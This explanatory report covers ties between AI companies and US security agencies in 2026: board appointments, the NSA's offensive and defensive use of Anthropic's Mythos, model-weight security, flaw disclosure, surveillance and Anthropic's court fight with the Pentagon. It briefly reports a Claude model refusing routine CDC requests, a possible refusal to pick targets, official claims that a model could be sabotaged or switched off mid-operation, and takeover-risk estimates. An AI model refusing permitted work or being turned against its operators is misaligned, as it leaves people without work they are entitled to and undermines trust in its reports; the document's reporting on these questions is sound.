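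Accounts of Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board disagree about whether he still works for the government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he "served" as a senior adviser at CAISI. Financial News reports he left CAISI but still advises a safety office in the Commerce Department. But the OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at CAISI and would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano doesn't mention a government post in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The Foundation's account is the most convincing, because he would have no reason to recuse himself from work he no longer did.

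According to the same announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI's company board, although Axios reported that he was joining it as well as the nonprofit's board. He does have a vote on the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. He also sits with Nakasone on the Foundation's safety committee.

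He can legally hold both jobs if he keeps them apart. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, government employees generally may not work on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. That rules out government work on OpenAI's models. Testing a rival's model could also affect OpenAI, for example by delaying a competing product, which is probably why his recusal covers every evaluation.

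This arrangement protects OpenAI's competitors, but it deprives the government of an expert in the centre's main work. The centre could hardly spare him. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Christiano has spoken about AI risk in terms unlikely to reassure regulators. In his statement, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. By November, he had raised the one-year figure to about 10% and wanted AI companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about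 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The companies haven't stopped, but as a director with a vote on the safety committee, he can at least raise the matter with the people who decide.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Career officers usually take about 16 years to reach that rank. The four joined a new unit, Detachment 201, where they were to spend roughly 120 hours a year advising the Army on technology.

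The first three kept jobs at companies that sold to the Pentagon or wanted to. The Army swore them in on 13 June, and three days later the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing shows how easily a part-time officer's two jobs can overlap, though an officer can't have won that contract for his employer in three days. Section 208 bars such officers from working on government matters that affect their employers' finances. It doesn't stop them from learning, through ordinary Army work, what the Army will want to buy in a few years, which is useful to a supplier even if nobody discusses a contract.

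### What the law allows

As a director, Nakasone owes his legal duties to OpenAI, and his only obligation to the NSA is to keep its secrets. American company law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own or anyone else's, so a director who secretly favoured a spy agency at the company's expense would break it.

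OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated mission and the interests of others the company affects. The company also agreed with state attorneys general that on safety and security its directors would consider only the mission, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A former general on the board could still be guided by military concerns, because a director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits when the American armed forces have better AI than China's. Courts rarely overrule directors who make such judgments honestly and carefully.

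A security clearance is a finding that the government can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. To see classified information, the holder must also sign a secrecy agreement and need that information for a particular job. Officials lose this access when they leave government, though a company with classified contracts can sponsor them for new access. A board member with a clearance can then discuss a secret project with cleared colleagues in an approved room, but can't tell the rest of the board about it or put the documents into a model that the company sells.

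Most of the limits on former officials concern contact with the government. Section 207 of the federal criminal code, which covers most people leaving the executive branch, has three rules that matter here:

- For life, former officials may not try to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially and it involved particular parties at the time.
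- For two years, the same ban covers specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year of service, even if they did no work on them.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old department or agency on behalf of someone else to ask for official action on any subject.

The lifetime ban covers only matters between particular parties. Nakasone announced the NSA's AI Security Center in 2023, but setting up a general programme isn't such a matter, so the ban wouldn't stop him from later talking to the centre about OpenAI. Section 207 also mostly restricts contact with officials. On the first day at a company, a former procurement chief can explain how to write a winning bid, provided that somebody else delivers it.

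Congress closed part of this gap in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. Officers with three or four stars may not lobby the Defense Department for two years after they leave. Those with one or two stars must wait a year, and civilians of equivalent grades face the same limits. The ban includes research and planning in support of others' lobbying. But it covers only lobbying of senior officials, so a retired general may be able to approach a colonel who runs a programme once the one-year contact ban has ended.

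For Driscoll, the one-year ban on contacting his old department lasts until about September 2027. The lobbying ban should last until 2028, assuming the Pentagon treats a former Army secretary like a four-star general. OpenAI's emphasis on allies partly avoids both bans, because he can still advise the Polish defence ministry, for example, on how to use AI. For his first year, though, he is not allowed to help a foreign government influence American officials.

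### What studies of the revolving door found

The revolving door, meaning the movement of people between the government and the companies it regulates or buys from, is much older in defence than in AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2008 that 52 large defence contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and procurement officials in 2006, about two-thirds of them at seven companies. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen. In 2021, the GAO reported that 14 of the largest contractors had employed 1,718 such former officials in 2019.

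The share is even higher at the top of the armed forces, and by that standard Nakasone's move to a company board was ordinary. In a 2023 report for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, William Hartung and Dillon Fisher found that 26 of 32 (81%) four-star generals and admirals who had retired in the previous five years had gone to work for the arms industry as directors, advisers, executives, lobbyists or investors.

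These counts don't show what the companies gained. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser's *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014) examined how share prices responded to the job moves of Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees under six administrations. A company's shares tended to rise when it hired a former Pentagon official or when one of its own people got a Pentagon job. Investors evidently expected such moves to make the company money, but they might have been counting on good advice, contacts or favours.

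*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, does more to separate the value of knowledge from the value of contacts. It examines lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%. They still knew just as much about lawmaking, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

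An AI company may differ from an arms manufacturer because most of its customers are outside the government and it may need help guarding against spies more than help with sales. But the lobbying study is a reason to doubt a company's claim that it hired a former official only for their expertise.

### Expertise, contracts and influence

There is good public evidence that some of these people have expertise the companies need. Few people know more than a former NSA director about how foreign spies might steal a model's weights. Christiano's research qualifies him to judge whether a model is safe. But outsiders can't see whether this expertise changes what the companies do. A published list of any releases that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed, with its reasons, would be much better evidence of that than the members' biographies.

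The evidence that former officials help companies win contracts is mostly circumstantial. Lee's reading of Driscoll's job is plausible, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI as more deft in Washington than its competitors. In February 2026, with former NSA director Nakasone on its board, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. But in July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's, though none of them had a former NSA director on its board. Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence against the idea that former officials reliably bring in contracts. Its advisory council included a former acting defence secretary, but within months the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

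Companies may also want former officials to help them shape regulation, as critics told Financial News. Ball is the clearest example, since he helped draft Trump's Action Plan and now works on OpenAI's policy towards frontier AI. But he also publicly criticizes both the industry and the government, so he may not always argue for what OpenAI wants, and his change of employer alone doesn't make him a disguised lobbyist.

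Snowden's fear that the state controls companies through its former officials has the weakest evidence. A retired general has no legal duty to obey the NSA, and no public document shows Nakasone acting on its behalf. After decades in the military, he might still see problems the way the agency does, and OpenAI might then cooperate with the agency without anyone giving an order. That kind of influence is real, but outsiders have almost no way to measure it.

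A president has little need of a friendly director on a company's board when he can publicly threaten its contracts. In September 2025, Trump demanded that Microsoft fire Lisa Monaco, who had served in two Democratic administrations, and pointed to the company's large government contracts. He had already revoked her security clearance.

The NSA now tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability as part of the government's voluntary review. Nakasone's one-year ban on contacting the agency ended in early 2025, and his two-year lobbying ban ended a year later, so he can legally call his former colleagues about a test of his own company's model. There is no public sign that he has. OpenAI could promise that he won't, much as its Foundation published the terms of Christiano's recusal.

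## What do the intelligence agencies do with AI companies?

The NSA tests AI companies' models for hacking ability. American intelligence agencies also use the models, study the companies' foreign competitors, invest in start-ups and help developers keep spies out. The arrangement is awkward because the NSA does much of this protective work and also breaks into foreign computers.

### The NSA and Mythos

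The NSA started using Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) first reported this on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources. Most of the roughly 40 organisations with access to the model were scanning their own systems for flaws.

CISA, which defends civilian government networks, still lacked Mythos two days later, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By July it was using the model to look for flaws in government code, The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. An agency that attacks foreign networks therefore had Mythos before CISA, whose role is only defensive.

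The NSA first used Anthropic's Mythos model on its own systems, then used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring how to use it in attacks, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that it wasn't clear whether those engineers took part in live operations.

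The fullest account is a New York Times story from August, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Tests of whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks were still under way. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model, and a recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

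This is good evidence that the NSA uses Mythos to look for ways into foreign networks, but it doesn't establish that the agency has stolen anything with the model's help.

Senator Mark Warner may have misunderstood what the NSA did with Mythos. In June, he said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him the model took only hours to get into nearly all of the country's classified systems. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such testers may start with knowledge or access that a foreign spy lacks, so their speed isn't a reliable guide to what China could do. Still, if they did get into most of the classified systems in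 hours, those systems badly needed repair.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). In section 4 of NSPM-11, Trump tried to make that dependence easier to manage. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their buying rules so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several companies. He also asked for a plan for computing facilities secure enough for secret work, a test range for AI, and exchanges for agencies to share data and models.

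### Collecting on foreign AI

Section 4 also requires the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. The order covers chips, data centres and models, and how other countries use them. Such work can produce advisories like the September one on distillation, in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies.

AI companies need the intelligence agencies' help because each company sees only part of what is going on. Anthropic can tell that a thousand accounts are asking oddly similar questions, but it may not know who pays for them or whether the same customers are doing this to OpenAI. An intelligence agency can intercept messages or recruit someone who knows. The companies' records also help the agencies work out what Chinese developers are trying to copy.

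Trump's instruction covers not only theft but also foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American economic security or "strategic competitiveness". Read literally, that could include a European law that costs American companies money. The State Department is also supposed to share findings with allies, who may wonder whether the agencies are studying them too.

Biden's 2022 executive order on signals intelligence barred intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. Under that rule, the agencies can warn OpenAI that a Chinese company is attacking its servers, but they would find it much harder to justify telling OpenAI how that company trains its models so cheaply.

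### In-Q-Tel

The CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent non-profit that invests in start-ups whose products might be useful to intelligence agencies. One of its best-known early investments was in Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought in 2004. Keyhole's software became Google Earth. In AI, In-Q-Tel has backed Primer, which makes software that summarises large collections of documents for analysts.

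In-Q-Tel usually invests a few million dollars or less, often with an agreement to adapt the product for an agency. That can matter a great deal to a start-up, especially if it leads to customers who can't say publicly what they want. But an investment of that size gives the agencies almost no influence over a company like OpenAI, which spends billions on computing. In-Q-Tel is more useful for getting specialised tools built around frontier models than for influencing the models themselves.

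In-Q-Tel's investments raise some of the same concerns as the revolving door. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of the firm's trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded.

### Helping companies keep spies out

The NSA's main office for protecting AI companies is its AI Security Center. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that it is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps arms manufacturers and other companies defend their networks. In April 2024, the AI Security Center joined CISA, the FBI and allied agencies in publishing advice on running AI systems securely. One recommendation was to keep model weights in tightly restricted storage, isolated from other systems. The AI Security Center also works with CAISI on testing models, and lends its experts to a study of how to run commercial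 models on the government's most secret networks.

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gives the centre a larger job. By 3 October, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships through it with "willing" companies. The memorandum lists several kinds of help:

- Sharing threat intelligence, for example by warning a company that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers.
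- Joint red-team exercises, in which government and company experts look for weaknesses together.
- Help with vetting staff.
- Security research that companies can't do alone.
- Better physical and computer security at data centres.
- Technical support like that which the government already gives arms manufacturers.

The NSA confirmed on 8 December that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)).

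The government can help AI companies vet job applicants by checking FBI files, which the companies can't search themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes stricter checks for employees with more access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models would be asked about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a security clearance, with checks that continue after they are hired.

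California law makes it harder for AI companies to screen applicants for spies. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant, it must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. This could require a company to show a suspected spy the evidence against him. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. But a loyal researcher who lost access because of an error in a secret file would then have no way to correct it, so the government would need to offer some kind of appeal.

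### How secure are the weights?

The agencies worry about many kinds of attack, including sabotage, but theft of a model's weights is the most serious because a single success can give a rival the finished product, and the company can't get the stolen copy back. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for protecting unreleased models in particular. These are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

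Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional criminal looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
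| 3 | Crime syndicate or malicious insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The largest jump in money is from level 4 to level 5. This jump also matters most to the national-interest argument, because a government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would have strong reason to make theft a top priority, and would find the best American model well worth a billion dollars. A company that can stop criminals may therefore still be far from stopping China. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it didn't claim to be able to stop the most capable states.

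Limiting how fast data can leave a building is a useful defence. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, making a one-terabyte file. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company let only ten gigabytes a day leave the servers, the same theft would take 100 days, giving guards a much better chance to notice. Customers could still get answers, because text takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, ten gigabytes is enough for 2.5 billion tokens a day. But the limit doesn't help if an insider can carry out a disk, so the higher levels also require strict control of people and equipment.

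Companies probably can't reach level 5 without the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and the coordination between them. The version published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says a leading developer's software can run to billions of lines of code (IFP). Nobody can check that much code by hand. Models like Mythos could do much of the checking, but the company would have to trust the model with the defences of the computers it runs on.

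### What would need a new law?

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their models, but they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. If China stole a model and used it to attack American power stations, most of the damage would fall on other people. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

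A president can do a lot without Congress as long as the companies agree. The agencies can already share intelligence with a company, advise it on security, and, if it consents, attack its systems as a test. They can also require better security from companies that want government contracts. Trump could offer the help in section 4(c) in a memorandum because all of it requires only the companies' agreement and powers the agencies already have.

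Helping a company that refuses is much harder. Requiring every frontier developer to reach level 4, whether or not it sells to the government, would almost certainly take a new law, as would overriding California's rules on background checks. Just Security suggests a narrow federal law that sets aside only the procedural requirements that cause trouble, and only for sensitive AI jobs. Congress would also have to approve funding for a programme to reach level 5, even if the programme created no new powers.

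Under the voluntary approach, companies with weak security may be the least willing to let the NSA inspect them. This is a serious gap, because a thief needs to find only one such company with a good enough model.

### Exploiting flaws and fixing them

When Mythos finds a flaw in Windows, the NSA can tell Microsoft, which will repair it and protect American hospitals and banks. Or the NSA can keep the flaw secret and use it to get into Chinese computers, leaving the hospitals exposed in the meantime. General Rudd has to care about both, since he is responsible for securing military and classified networks and also commands the military's hackers.

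The NSA has made this choice badly before. For more than five years it exploited a Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

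The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the software's maker must submit it to a board. The board includes the NSA and the CIA, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want the flaw repaired. Its members consider how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what the government could learn by exploiting it. They try to agree, and vote if they can't. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they must review that decision every year.

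The board's review is a check on the NSA, which can't lawfully decide alone whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In January 2020 the agency publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw that it could have exploited. But the NSA also acts as the board's secretariat, and agreements with companies or foreign governments can restrict what the board discloses. The public sees little of the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept.

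AI may find more flaws than a process of that size can handle. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos in about five months. If the NSA found a tenth as many over the same period, the board would have to decide roughly ten cases every working day. It would need either many more staff or a rule that most flaws are disclosed automatically.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw has an 89% chance of staying undisclosed for two years. If AI models raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would fall to 25%. With models like GLM-5.3 free to download, the NSA should now assume that rivals will find much of what it finds. The exception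 is software that Americans hardly use, such as the programs that run a Chinese military network, because keeping those flaws secret puts few Americans at risk.

The same conflict affects the testing of AI models. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency already has a central role in the voluntary review, for which it helps run a classified benchmark. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards would normally tell the company. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the method secret if a foreign army uses the same model. The 2017 process was written for flaws in ordinary software and may not cover such methods.

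Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the testing. That would reduce the conflict, but a civilian agency would still need the NSA's help, because few people outside it know enough about how states attack networks to judge whether a model makes such attacks easier. A reasonable compromise would let the NSA supply the experts while a civilian agency decides what to test and guarantees that the company gets the results.

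Outsiders find it hard to judge the NSA's motives, as a dispute in December 2026 showed. Reuters and others reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They also reported that AI laboratories had paused their work in the field under pressure from the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

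There is a good defensive reason for such a request. If an AI model found a way to break a common form of encryption, publishing it before banks and governments had switched to another form would be a disaster. But the NSA also reads foreign messages, so a secret weakness would be extremely valuable to it. The disclosure board doesn't resolve this conflict, because it decides what the government does with flaws the government has found, not what a private laboratory may study.

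### Surveillance

The loudest civil liberties complaint about NSPM-11 is that Trump removed Biden's restrictions on AI use. Biden's NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required extra checks on other risky uses. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump put nothing comparable in its place. But EPIC wrote this four days after he signed the memorandum, and he had given officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. He also ordered a classified annex, and the public can't check whether it protects anyone's rights.

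In section 2(d) of the memorandum, Trump barred the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" or to censor free speech. He also required them to follow the Constitution and the laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens". EPIC points out that those protections also cover many non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum can't take away rights that the Constitution or Congress has granted, so the wording matters less in court than it might inside an agency. An analyst there could read it as permission to be less careful with a green-card holder's privacy.

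A more serious problem is that a ban on unlawful surveillance still permits lawful surveillance, which AI makes much more powerful. The shortage of analysts used to protect people's privacy even where the law didn't. The NSA, for example, has bought internet records. An analyst who read one record a minute, eight hours each working day, would need more than 80 years to read ten million of them. If each record were 100 tokens long, a model could read them all for $25,000 at the price Anthropic charged for Mythos, plus the cost of its answers.

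The NSA wants to end that shortage. Its cybersecurity chief said in September that AI would be "much faster" at work that now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Most of the agency's work concerns foreigners, so its interest in AI doesn't mean it will use AI on Americans' records. Searching intercepted messages for a planned attack is a good use of a model.

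Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than Trump's language suggests, but doubts that people will trust this White House to restrain itself. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides what counts as unlawful, and he wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. A law would be harder for a later president to undo than a memorandum, but it wouldn't cover purchased records unless Congress also restricted the purchases. The House passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

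## Can an AI company refuse military uses of its models?

An AI company can refuse to sell its models for surveillance without waiting for Congress to restrict the practice. Anthropic tried this in February 2026. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk and signing deals with its competitors. One federal court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

### The contracts and the ultimatum

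*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the negotiations and sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

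Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. By January 2026, they allowed offensive hacking, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its limits on surveillance and on autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered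 his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

A promise to use Claude lawfully wouldn't have answered Amodei's concerns, because some surveillance of Americans, such as the NSA's purchases of internet records, is lawful, and no American law bans fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and in June the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected it to do so soon.

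Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

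Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In March 2020, Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. In 2023, Biden used another part of it to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests.

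An order to keep supplying Claude Gov on its existing terms would probably have been lawful, because the military was already using that product. It is less clear that Hegseth could have used the act to remove the two restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms, since its ordinary customers accept stricter ones. The government could have replied that the phrase covers matters such as price and payment, and that a supplier can't use its own terms to override a law meant for emergencies. No court appears to have settled this.

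The Pentagon might also have wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, because deleting a sentence from a contract doesn't change how a model behaves. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A Claude model might refuse to pick human targets even if the customer's contract allowed it.

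An order to retrain a model would have been the hardest for the government to defend. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to make them, so its case didn't test that rule. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to write software expressing views it rejected violated the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI used a different law to get an order for software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

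There is also a practical objection to forcing a company to train a model, because training involves many decisions that an outsider can't easily check. An official who feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude would have had little reason to trust a version he had forced the company to make.

Hegseth never carried out this threat. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the administration had apparently dropped it by the Friday deadline in favour of "something more dramatic".

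### The announcement and the formal designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

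Some accounts date the designation to February because of these posts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth used two laws. Both let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor, but they define the danger differently.

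| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Any federal agency |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

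Congress wrote the 2011 law because it feared that a globalised technology industry would let hostile suppliers hide malicious code in military systems. In 2012, Pentagon officials described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic was an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for secret work, and it had stated its objections openly.

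Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its demands amounted to a veto over how the military fought. He also complained that Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press.

### Two courts, two answers

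Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the case went to Judge Lin, who issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2011 law while the case continued.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

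Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the company didn't fit the 2011 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

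The evidence about motive was damaging to the Pentagon. Michael wrote his memorandum one working day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that to someone he considered a saboteur.

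The government's explanation also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. But the company can't reach a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and a week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

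Lin didn't accept all of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In his view, it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

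The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. A company doesn't have to be an adversary to count as "any person", so the 2018 law fits a domestic supplier more easily. But the definitions don't explain why Lin found a First Amendment violation and the D.C. Circuit found none in closely related decisions from the same week. Lin closely examined the officials' reasons for acting, while the appeals court gave more weight to their judgment about security.

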